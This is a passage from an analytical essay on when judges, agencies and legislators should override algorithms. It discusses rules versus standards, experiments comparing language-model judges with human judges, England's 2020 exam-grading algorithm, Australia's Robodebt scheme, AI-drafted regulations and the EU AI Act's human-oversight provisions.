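The clearest statistical sign that conditions have changed is a rise in errors on recent cases, especially if most of them are in the same direction. If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, eight errors in a row will fall on the same side by chance only once in 128 times. Weekly sales and flu figures tend to resemble those of the week before, so a longer run is needed as evidence, but Google overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, which is far more than enough. Bit by Bit's *Forecasting and nowcasting* recommends comparing any forecast with a simple baseline. If a complex tool starts doing worse than last week's figure, its users have good reason to suspect that something has changed, and they can use last week's figure instead.

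A new law can give judges reason to doubt a risk tool's scores before any errors appear. Suppose a law allows defendants to attend hearings by video from 1 March. The tool's data on missed hearings come from when defendants had to attend in person. A judge therefore has good reason to discount the risk score of someone who missed earlier hearings because of a long journey, but the law gives no reason to discount the score of a defendant who left the country to avoid trial.

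Another early sign is an input outside the range of the machine's past data. If a shop has never cut prices by more than 20%, its tool has no direct evidence about a half-price sale. Software can flag this before the sale begins by comparing the planned discount with the range of earlier ones. A combination of inputs can also be new, such as a familiar discount on a product the shop has never discounted.

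These signs show that the machine's answer may be wrong, but usually not by how much. A planner with results from a half-price sale at another shop has a sound basis for changing the forecast, but one who only expects a sale to be popular is likely to raise the forecast too far, as staff did at the companies Fildes and colleagues studied.

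## Does automation favour rules or standards?

A planner who expects a half-price sale can change a single forecast. Lawmakers write for cases they haven't seen, so they have to decide in advance how much room to give officials for such changes. A rule such as a speed limit leaves officials almost no room, while a standard such as reasonable care leaves them plenty. Automation makes both kinds of law easier to apply, so it isn't obvious which it favours. Overrides affect the answer because they can make a rule work like a standard.

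### What rules and standards cost

Kaplow treats the choice as a question of when to pay for information. To set a good speed limit, officials must study accidents, road surfaces and traffic before anyone gets a fine. With a standard they can skip most of that work, but every driver then has to guess what a court will consider reasonable, and every court has to work it out afterwards. Officials do the research behind a rule only once, however many cases the rule settles. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, counts the costs that private people bear as well as those of officials. The rule is therefore cheaper when

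number of cases > extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving each time someone applies it

Suppose a rule costs £1 million to write and £20 to apply to each case, while a standard costs £100,000 to write and £200 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 5,000 cases. A large country has far more speeding cases than that every year, which helps explain why it has speed limits. A court may hear only a few dozen disputes about whether a company's directors acted fairly in a merger, and no two will be much alike, so a standard makes more sense there.

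Rules are often criticised for prohibiting some harmless conduct and allowing some harmful conduct. Kaplow attributes this to simplicity, which is separate from whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A rule can be detailed, with one speed limit for dry roads, another for rain and a third for the half-hour before school starts. A court can also apply a standard crudely, by considering only how fast the car was going. Lawmakers mostly keep rules simple because detail takes a lot of work to write and is hard for drivers to remember, and computers could reduce both problems.

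Cass Sunstein's article "Problems with Rules" (1995) explains why adding detail to a rule won't entirely stop it from misfiring in cases its drafters didn't foresee. A speed limit written for ordinary traffic also applies to someone driving a bleeding passenger to hospital on an empty road. Sunstein adds that a rule which gives absurd results can lead officials to use discretion covertly. A police officer who stops the driver may decide not to write a ticket. That is also an override, but nobody records it, so nobody can check whether officers make the same allowance for everyone.

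### One speed limit, three predictions

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett expect machines to make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), they predict that lawmakers will set a goal and machines will translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, covering every possible situation. A driver near a school might see a speed limit of 34 km/h on the dashboard at 8.40 on a wet Tuesday, and 58 km/h on the same road at midnight. The driver knows the limit before acting, as with a rule, and the limit fits the circumstances, as with a standard.

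Somebody still has to set the goal. Suppose the machine chooses the speed *v* that minimises

*a*/*v* + *bv*²

where the first term is the cost of travel time and the second is the harm from accidents. The best speed is the cube root of *a*/2*b*. If that is 50 km/h, doubling the weight on accidents (*b*) lowers it to about 40. Traffic data can show how many people are hurt at each speed, but not how many minutes of travel an injury is worth. Legislators who enact "safe and efficient travel" and leave the weights to an engineer have really written a standard, and the engineer has decided what it means.

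In *Law's Algorithm*, McGinnis and Wasick (2014) expect cheap computation to favour standards. McGinnis illustrates the argument in *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* (Law & Liberty) with Montana, which replaced its numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. This led to a lot of litigation, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it didn't give drivers enough notice of what it required. An app could now give that notice by searching past decisions and predicting what speed a court would find reasonable given the weather, the road and the time of day.

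The app and the micro-directive might both show a driver 34 km/h, but only the micro-directive's number is law. The app's number is a forecast of what a court will decide, and the court remains free to disagree. A judge who rejects the forecast is still doing what the standard requires, but would need some authority to depart from a micro-directive.

Fagan and Levmore expect rules where measurement is easy and standards where it is hard. On a busy motorway, sensors record millions of journeys and the link between rain, speed and crashes is fairly steady, so a machine can write a finely tuned rule. It can't do that for a street where electric scooters appeared last month, because it has too little data. A detailed set of rules can also overfit. For example, it might lower the speed limit on Thursdays because a quiet street's only three accidents all happened on that day.

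Kaplow's comparison shows why the first two predictions differ. If machines cut the extra cost of writing the detailed rule from £900,000 to £150,000, the rule becomes worthwhile after 833 cases instead of 5,000. If they instead cut the cost of applying the standard from £200 to £30, the rule saves only £10 per case and needs 90,000 cases. If both costs fall, it needs 15,000. Cheaper computation can therefore favour either rules or standards, depending on which cost falls more. Fagan and Levmore also consider the harm done when the machine gets the content wrong, which the comparison leaves out. I find their prediction the most useful of the three because lawmakers can use it to work out what to look at before they choose.

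### How overrides turn one form into the other

If a judge may set a rule aside whenever its result seems wrong, using that power means working out the right result in every case, which is the work the rule was meant to save. In the example above, each case would cost £20 for applying the rule and £200 for checking the result, which is more than the standard costs on its own. If the judge may depart from the rule only on a few narrow grounds, which come up in 2% of cases, the average cost is £24, so a rule with narrow exceptions is still a rule for practical purposes.

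A standard turns into a rule when a machine applies it and nobody overrides the machine. If every court accepts the app's calculation that 34 km/h was reasonable near the school, 34 km/h becomes the speed limit there, although no legislator voted for it and drivers may have no way to find out how the app reached it.

Courts were turning standards into rules long before they had computers. A court decides that one driver's speed was unreasonable, later courts follow it, and after enough cases lawyers can say what speed counts as unreasonable. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) examines the US Supreme Court's attempts to forbid lower courts from hardening its standards in this way. Coenen thinks the Court should forbid this sparingly, because doing so cuts lower courts out of lawmaking and makes it harder for the Court to refine its own standards. This argument supports letting judges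 build rules out of cases more than it supports letting a machine do so, since a judge who hardens a standard publishes reasons that the next court can question. And if courts stop disagreeing with the machine, the new decisions it learns from will only repeat its own.

Whether an algorithm works as a rule or a standard depends more on how people use their power to override it than on what the law calls it. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release, so the tool worked rather like a rule when it recommended release and much more like a standard when it recommended detention.

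### Why follow a rule that is wrong in this case?

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer discusses a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy the customers. The ban keeps out even a quiet dog that would annoy nobody. If the owner lets in every dog that seems quiet, the ban no longer has any effect, because the owner is judging each dog by whether it will annoy customers. Schauer argues that a rule makes a difference only if people sometimes follow it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose.

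Schauer defends the seemingly irrational practice of following a rule even where it defeats its own purpose. He argues that whoever decides when the rule has failed will sometimes be wrong, and may be wrong more often than the rule. The bail evidence supports this, since most judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it. Rules also divide authority. When a legislature fixes a speed limit, it decides that police officers and magistrates won't set one, even if some of them would choose better.

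Overrides also make outcomes depend more on who decides the case. Suppose a release grid recommends releasing everybody with the lowest scores. Half the judges in a court always comply, and the other half detain one such defendant in five. A low-scoring defendant's chance of going to jail is then either zero or 20%, depending on the judge, and a defence lawyer can't tell which until the rota comes out. Each detention may have a respectable reason, so the unequal treatment is visible only to somebody who compares the judges.

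Schauer recognised that equal treatment is a weaker argument for rules than it looks. A rule treats cases alike when they match in the respects it mentions, though they may differ in other important respects. Fining a driver on the way to hospital the same amount as one showing off to friends, because both were doing 80 km/h, is consistent but hard to call fair.

A judge needs a much stronger reason to override a rule against someone who relied on it than to excuse someone who broke it, because predictability matters much more in the first case. A driver who is fined for going unreasonably fast at 48 km/h in a 50 zone has been punished despite relying on the law, whereas excusing a driver who speeds to reach a hospital surprises nobody who obeyed the limit.

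### The case for equity

The oldest argument for individual judgement is Aristotle's. He argued that laws are general, so some cases don't fit them, and that equity corrects the law in those cases. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman call this equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgement. They contrast it with codified justice, which puts standardisation first. They expect AI to change the courts' values most in criminal cases and appeals, where many people think equitable justice matters most.

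Re and Solow-Niederman argue that AI judges will change what people want from courts. Machines are efficient and at least appear impartial, so people who get used to them may come to value consistency more and mercy less. The law could also become harder to understand and more alienating. Re and Solow-Niederman consider dividing the work between human and AI judges, but think this would create other difficulties.

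If they are right, the change could affect how researchers count overrides. Scoring every departure from the formal law as an error favours codified justice. In New York, for example, state law told bail judges to consider only the risk of flight, but many also considered how serious the crime was and whether the public would be safe. A formalist, who thinks judges should apply the law as written, sees this as undermining the statute. Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Judge AI* that a legal realist could see it as a normal part of the legal system. Realists hold that judges also respond to morality and policy, and some think this keeps the law from producing absurd or unpopular results.

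Equity also has drawbacks. Bernstein (2025), in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, argues that the US Supreme Court relies too much on standards of its own making, which often lead to inconsistent and unworkable results in lower courts. Individual judgement is harder to defend when mercy depends on which judge hears the case. The realist's argument is strongest when a judge can explain what the rule's drafters overlooked, rather than simply disagreeing with them.

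### Language models in the judge's seat

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested which kind of judge a language model resembles. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. In the appeal, a commander convicted of helping an army commit war crimes argued that his support had not been specifically directed at the crimes. The precedent favoured upholding the conviction in some versions of the case and reversing it in others. The defendant either deeply regretted the war or mocked the tribunal, which should have made little or no difference to the legal question.

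The defendant's remorse made a large difference to the judges. When the precedent supported conviction, they upheld the conviction every time for the unrepentant defendant but only about 40% of the time for the remorseful one. GPT-4o upheld it in 24 of 25 runs for one defendant and all 25 for the other. Law students who took the same test behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges. Only about eight judges saw each version, so the exact percentages mean little, but the contrast is hard to dismiss.

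GPT-4o was less faithful to precedent than this suggests. Its overall results imply that it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when the precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect it was biased towards agreeing with the lower court. They also had to give GPT-4o summaries of the longest documents, which may have weakened the precedent's effect.

Posner and Saran (2025) then tried to make GPT-4o less formalist. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it often mentioned the defendant's remorse and then set it aside. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it gave policy reasons for upholding the conviction and upheld it every time. In the first version of the study, they concluded that the model was "a formalist judge, not a human judge". Some newer models responded to sympathy, but in 12 of 14 repetitions with various models and settings, the decisions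 were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

### A rule and a standard in the same experiment

Their next study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), compares rules and standards directly. It uses a car accident case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A court had put a seriously injured passenger's pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judge had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which had no cap.

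Judges told they sat in Wyoming had to follow a rule that applies the law of the place of the accident. Judges told they sat in South Dakota had to follow a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived. In some versions the accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, and in others the two states were swapped.

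The human judges followed the law 52% of the time, while GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs. The table shows how often the judges followed the law in different versions of the case. These rates are calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report, with each version weighted equally.

| Judges who followed the law | Law pointed to full damages | Law pointed to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** (Wyoming) | about 88% | about 67% |
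| **Standard** (South Dakota) | about 65% | about 26% |

Each figure is based on roughly 15 judges, and the gap between rule and standard is statistically significant in one of Posner and Saran's analyses but not in another. The pattern is still plausible. Judges seem to have disliked cutting a badly injured woman's damages by two-thirds, and they avoided it more often when the law gave them discretion. Sympathy for either party had no clear effect, so the judges seem to have been influenced more by a view about full compensation.

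Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. Older or weaker models scored between 92% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 50% (Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1). Like the judges, several of them followed the rule more often than the standard. GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the state where both people lived, so it followed the standard every time and never followed the rule. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and there is no obvious reason to expect the stronger models of late 2026 to apply a plain rule less reliably.

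The perfect score on the standard is harder to interpret. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota test had only one right answer. Under that test, courts consider several connections, including the place of the injury, and the state where both people live is only "likely" to matter most. One human judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, and thought the shared home trivial by comparison. GPT-5's answer followed the shared home in all 100 of its runs under the standard. If the law allowed either answer, GPT-5 was applying a reasonable rule without exception rather than weighing the connections in each case.

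The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of legal form from judges' own preferences, because the two states' laws differed in what they favoured as well as in whether they were rules or standards. A judge who thinks the place of an accident should always decide the matter will appear to follow the law in Wyoming and disregard it in South Dakota.

### Do models ever weigh law against justice?

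*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, that compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case, but the models mostly did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the rules. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

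A model's strictness therefore depends partly on its instructions. Whoever writes "apply the law" or "reach a just result" in the prompt has made much of the choice between codified and equitable justice. These models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are well behind the best of 2026, and newer ones may be better at weighing both considerations. That would need to be tested, because GPT-5's results suggest that models have become more formalist as they have improved.

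Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found something similar in criminal sentencing, where every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study takes this as a sign of greater accuracy, but that holds only if the average is about right. If judges as a group sentence some offence too harshly, a model that reproduced their average exactly would be consistently too harsh.

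Consistent decisions can still be biased. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, language models returned guilty verdicts in 21% of decisions, compared with 49% for people. The models showed some of the same biases as the human participants, including one against white defendants. They also judged guilt more likely when the alleged victim had reported the crime sooner, a factor that hardly affected people's judgments.

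None of this shows whether the strict judge is better. Posner and Saran think the resemblance to law students counts against the models, since few people would want students as judges. I'm not convinced this is a strong objection, because students may lack the experience to run a trial and still be right about what a precedent requires. But the comparison does show that beginners can follow the formal law well, so a high score for doing so is weak evidence that a model could do the rest of a judge's job.

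### When should a judge depart from the model?

If the law is a rule, a judge who disagrees with a model should first check which of them has made a mistake. Some of the judges in the accident case probably misread the file, most often about which state the passenger lived in, and a model's answer might have prompted them to look again. GPT-4.1 applied the wrong test whenever the case was in Wyoming. A judge who noticed that should override it, and wouldn't need a theory of equity to justify it.

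But when the model has applied the right rule to the right facts, a Wyoming judge who thinks the Kansas cap unjust has no more reason to override the model than to ignore the rule if there were no model. An open way to object is to ask whether the cap itself is lawful. Kansas's supreme court struck it down in 2019 because it violated the right to a jury trial. The court gave reasons, and its decision applied to every injured person in the state, whereas a judge who quietly picks Nebraska law helps only one plaintiff, and the next plaintiff's result still depends on chance.

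Rules also have gaps that their drafters would have filled if they had thought of them, such as how to treat a driver speeding to hospital. If the law allows an exception for emergencies, a model set to apply the speed limit may give that exception too little weight, and the judge should give it full weight. Judges have good reason to override the model when they can point to a fact the drafters evidently didn't have in mind and they would excuse anyone else in the same position.

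A judge applying a standard has more reason to depart from a model's recommendation, because the law requires a judgement and the model may have supplied a rule. The danger is that the judge won't notice. *The art of judging in the era of AI* (Schwartz, 2026) calls this "discretion flattening". A model can state the law correctly, summarise the facts and recommend a reasonable result, and still give the judge the impression that no other result was available. Schwartz, who is a judge, accepts that a clerk's persuasive memo can do the same, but thinks people may trust the analysis more when it comes from a machine. No experiment has yet tested this on judges. The evidence from bail suggests that many of them are willing to ignore a machine, but a score of 5 out of 6 is much easier to ignore than three well-argued pages.

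A judge applying a standard should therefore treat the model's answer as evidence of which result the written sources favour, and then weigh the factors independently. But that freedom can also hide the real reason for a decision. A judge who finds that Nebraska has the most significant relationship to the accident could ask whether the answer would be the same if Nebraska had the cap and Kansas didn't. If not, the judge is deciding on the basis of the cap and should say so. The table suggests that quite a few judges' answers would have changed.

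In some cases the factors will still balance, and either answer will be defensible. A model can settle these as quickly as any others, and for small disputes that may be good enough. Posner and Saran can imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes that need only the mechanical application of rules, with human judges reviewing the results. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the American Arbitration Association already has an AI-driven platform, one of several that promise much cheaper decisions. But for close calls, Posner said in a lecture covered in the same article, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Part of the reason is that a model's stated arguments may not be what produced its decision. Judges don't always give their real reasons either, but they belong to a system of appeals and appointments through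 which other people can challenge them.

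## When should legislators and agencies overrule a machine?

Legislators and agencies can change a machine's results for everyone at once, as Kansas's supreme court did with the damages cap. A judge making a case-level override has to know whether the machine is wrong about one person. Officials making a tool-level override have to know whether the machine's errors share a cause and whether its replacement would do better. They may also have more freedom to choose the aim, since a bail judge must accept the one the law sets, but a legislature can decide that the machine was designed for the wrong one.

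### Repeated errors and scattered exceptions

Professor Glotz's broken leg justifies overriding the prediction only in his case, because it doesn't help anyone predict what other professors will do on Friday. If the cinema closes for repairs, the table is wrong about everyone who usually goes there, and correcting it one person at a time would make no sense.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a tool to check 10,000 claims a month. In one month it wrongly rejects 800 of them, all from the 2,000 seasonal workers who claim. Half of these people appeal and win, which costs £250 each in everyone's time, and the other half lose £600 each, so an error costs £425 on average. If the agency suspended the tool, its staff would check claims by hand for an extra £20 each and get 1% of them wrong, also at £425 per error. The table compares this month with one in which the tool makes only 100 errors, spread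 evenly over all kinds of claim.

| Monthly cost | 800 errors, all about seasonal workers | 100 scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool and correct cases on appeal | £340,000 | £42,500 |
| Suspend the tool for everyone | £242,500 | £242,500 |
| Suspend it only for seasonal workers | £48,500 | £82,500 |

When a tool's errors share a cause, correcting them one by one costs more than suspending the whole tool, and suspending it only where it fails costs far less than either. The agency should keep the tool and leave the exceptions to appeals if the errors are scattered.

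The agency could easily get this wrong if it counted only appeals. In the first case, the 400 appeals cost £100,000, less than suspending the tool for everyone. People who never complain bear the other £240,000. Somebody also has to collect and compare the successful appeals, since an official who sees one seasonal worker's appeal can't tell that there are hundreds like it.

If a tool does something the law forbids, the agency has to stop using it that way, even if the tool makes few errors.

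### Machines and precedents

Fagan and Levmore compare lawmakers who overrule AI with judges who overrule mistaken or outdated precedents. Precedents and trained models both apply answers from past cases to new ones, and both can outlast the conditions that made those answers sensible. Suppose a court held in 1950 that sellers must cancel orders by post, because post was the most reliable way to reach a buyer. Once buyers and sellers do business by email, a later court has good reason to overrule that decision.

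A later court can see that the basis for a precedent has gone because the earlier court gave its reason. A risk score that adds a point for an old missed hearing includes no such reason, because its designers chose that fact for how well it predicted. Officials can't tell from the formula that its basis has gone. They usually have to compare its predictions with recent outcomes, so overruling a machine tends to require data rather than the kind of argument used to overrule a precedent. A language model gives reasons, but they may not be what produced its answer.

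People also rely on precedents. Sellers may have written thousands of contracts around the rule about post, and some will lose money if a court changes it. Few people plan around the number of points in a bail score, so a bad score is easier to drop than a bad precedent. That difference disappears when people rely on a machine's output to know what they are allowed to do. If a dashboard displays a legal speed limit, officials can change the formula for tomorrow but shouldn't fine drivers who obeyed the limit displayed today.

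Courts keep some doubtful precedents for the sake of continuity. Lain's *Mostly Settled, but Right for Now* reviews a book in which Randy Kozel argues that deference to precedent lets legal rules endure as justices come and go. A formula needs less of this protection, because its replacement will also treat identical records the same way, whoever is on the bench. Lawmakers who treat a formula like a precedent will therefore probably be too cautious about overruling it, at least when they have evidence that it is failing and a better replacement.

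### England's exam grades

In 2020 the government canceled England's GCSE and A-level exams because of the pandemic. Students usually take GCSEs at 16 and A levels, which they use to apply to university, at 18. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to produce grades without exams. Schools sent in a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject, according to the Economics Observatory, and a key aim of Ofqual's algorithm was to avoid grade inflation. The algorithm combined the rankings with each school's past results. Suppose teachers gave an A to five of 20 students at a school where two usually got one. The algorithm would give an A to roughly the top two, and the other three would have needed a higher rank to get one.

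Students got their A-level results on 13 August. Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades* reports that the algorithm had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. Officials had some warning of the reaction, because Scotland had abandoned a similar adjustment two days earlier. Ofqual could also see the national totals before students saw their own grades.

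The government first tried to correct grades case by case. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, promised that students could appeal on the basis of their mock exams, but Ofqual withdrew its guidance on these appeals on 15 August, soon after publishing it. Individual appeals were a poor remedy for a method that had lowered nearly four in ten grades for the same reason. On 17 August, four days after results day, ministers and Ofqual announced in the UK Government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* that they were dropping the algorithm, which had produced "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". The decision came just in time for the GCSE results due that week, but they could have made it before results day.

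Each student then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's, according to FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). This would have raised grades even if both methods had been right on average. Suppose each method is equally likely to be half a grade too high or too low, independently of the other. The higher grade is then too high three times out of four, and a quarter of a grade too high on average.

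In practice, the teachers were also generous. An Ofqual evaluation summarised by TeachingTimes found that their grades were about half a grade higher on average than grades in earlier years. They were more generous in some subjects than in others, and Ofqual (2020) concluded that it would have to even out these differences to be fair to students in 2021. But the evaluation also found that teachers mostly hadn't introduced substantial new bias, and a later study, described in Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, found that the final grades treated students from poorer families fairly.

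The algorithm did better than the teachers at its stated aim of keeping grades in line with earlier years. Unlike a bail judge, ministers were free to set that aim aside, and they withdrew the algorithm because of its effect on individual students. Their choice helped students whose schools' past results had held down their grades. It also left 2019 school-leavers about half a grade worse off than 2020 school-leavers applying for the same jobs. Nobody can establish which set of grades was more accurate, because the exams never took place.

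### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their pay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. A computer took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly. The department demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't.

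Dividing a year's income evenly across fortnights works only for people with steady pay. It fits students especially badly, as Austaxpolicy points out, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student might earn A$13,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then claim benefits for 13 fortnights and truthfully report no pay. The computer would spread the money over the whole year, at A$500 a fortnight, and count A$6,500 as income the student hid while on benefits.

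In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. By the end of 2016 the public was complaining about wrong debts, and in January 2017 Human Services paused the scheme to make improvements. So the department could stop the machine without waiting for a court or parliament. The department restarted it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled Social Services in 2015. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

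Meanwhile, a tribunal was overriding the machine case by case. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Each decision could help the person who had appealed, but the department kept using the same calculation for everyone else. Overriding a bad tool case by case can even keep it in use, because the people most able to fight it no longer have a reason to complain.

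In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's second-highest law officer, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November, about five years after the first legal warning and nearly three after the pause, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the public inquiry. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, presumably including some that people really owed. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more, made against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid roughly A$751 million in total.

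In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, and The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Officials now need other evidence of income before they raise a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that departments attach any legal advice on that question. If that requirement had existed in 2015, ministers would have received the warning.

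The grading algorithm lasted four days after its results came out, while Robodebt lasted more than four years even though it probably did much more harm. Students got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Robodebt's letters went out over years to people who mostly didn't know one another, and the officials who had the legal advice didn't publish it.

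### Machines that help to write law

Governments now also use AI to write and revise the rules themselves. In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed its staff how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. ProPublica reports that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel wanted a rule to go from idea to finished draft in 30 days and said of quality, "We want good enough." The demonstration draft seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. Newer models may well avoid that mistake, but the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

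Other US projects review or cut existing rules. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, set up to cut federal spending, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, later noted that the mass deregulation had not yet happened. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that sorts public comments by whether they support, oppose or are neutral on a proposed rule.

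The United Arab Emirates is planning a more comprehensive system. In April 2025 its cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office, and the Government of Dubai Media Office forecast that AI would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. The forecast doesn't cover the quality of the laws. A January 2026 white paper proposes a live digital model of the country's laws that would suggest amendments and simulate their economic effects, according to a summary in UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The government was still developing the system that month, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

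Formally, people keep the final say in both the UAE and the US. The Emirati white paper calls AI an assistant and leaves the decision to people at "every critical point". In the US, a draft from the Department of Transportation would still go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews rules for the White House. Tech Policy Press explains that agencies must also give satisfactory reasons for a rule, defend any model they relied on, and respond to public comments. But Public Citizen, a campaign group, says that a planned deregulation tool called SweetREX would leave human approval to each agency's discretion.

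Nobody outside these governments seems to know how often officials change what the machine writes. *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez, 2025) reports that lawyers found it hard to learn even why, how and when US environmental agencies were using AI. Knowing how often and why officials change a rule's requirements would be more useful than a count of all their edits, since an official can correct 50 commas and miss a wrong safety limit.

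Lack of time is likely to limit how well staff review drafts. The general counsel said that Gemini needs no more than 20 minutes to produce one. If a specialist needs a 40-hour week to check a draft properly, one person running the tool could keep 120 specialists busy. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) argues that agencies should generate no more text than their staff can evaluate, and should avoid using a model where checking its answer takes as much work as producing one. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would have to redo the research to check that it fits all of them.

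### Deciding without a measured outcome

An agency that adopts a machine's draft may never learn whether the draft was a mistake, whereas a court eventually learns whether a released defendant returned to court. If accidents fall by 5% after a new rule on truck brakes, nobody sees what would have happened under the version the agency's engineers would have written. The effects may also take years to appear, and people may disagree about whether fewer accidents were worth the higher freight costs. Officials therefore need other ways to find faults in the machine's work.

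Public consultation can give officials information they don't have. A mechanic may point out that a proposed rule requires a part nobody makes any more. That comment should count for more than 10,000 form letters in favour, but a tool that only labels comments as supportive or opposed would not show its importance. Ascher suggests testing such tools on past rulemakings, for which the agency has already analysed the comments. Consultation works best when people can see how a proposal would affect them. Ofqual consulted on its grading method, but students couldn't see their own grades until results day.

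People can also comment on the machine's goal if officials publish it. Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, consider laws that consist partly of a learning algorithm, such as a pollution limit that adjusts itself as factories respond. Building such a law requires specifying exactly how bad each kind of error is, and the public can then debate those judgments. Cuéllar and Huq also warn that such a law could keep a past legislature's choices in force after support for them has faded.

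A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, would limit that danger. It would also shift the burden of proof to the law's supporters. Critics of Robodebt had to persuade the government to stop it. Under a two-year limit, its supporters would have had to argue for renewal in 2017, when complaints were at their height. This might not have been enough, because the official who misled the Ombudsman that year could have misled parliament too. Legislators need reliable evidence to decide on renewal, so the law should also specify what data the agency must collect before the law expires.

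Trials can supply some of that data. Suppose an agency applies a machine-drafted inspection rule in 20 districts chosen at random and keeps the old rule in 20 others. If each district has about 50 late inspections a year, the agency will soon see whether the new rule reduces delays. But if each district has a fatal accident only once in 50 years, the agency should expect 0.4 fatal accidents a year in each group, and it will learn almost nothing about safety from a one-year trial. For harms that rare, the agency still has to rely on engineers who can explain why the rule should work and on people who are free to challenge that explanation.

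## How should the power to override be designed and regulated?

A legislature that keeps a machine in use must still decide who may override it in individual cases, and by what procedure. Most laws on the subject ensure that somebody has this power, but few address whether that person is likely to use it well.

### What the law requires

The most detailed provision is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including some that courts use. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be free to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any situation. The design must help them to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not help much, since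 training about the bias did not reduce omission errors in the flight-simulator experiments.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each checker accepts 40% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones. If they judge independently, requiring both to agree will let through only 16% of the false matches but block 19% of the true ones. Separation matters because pairs who worked together in the simulator missed as much as people working alone.

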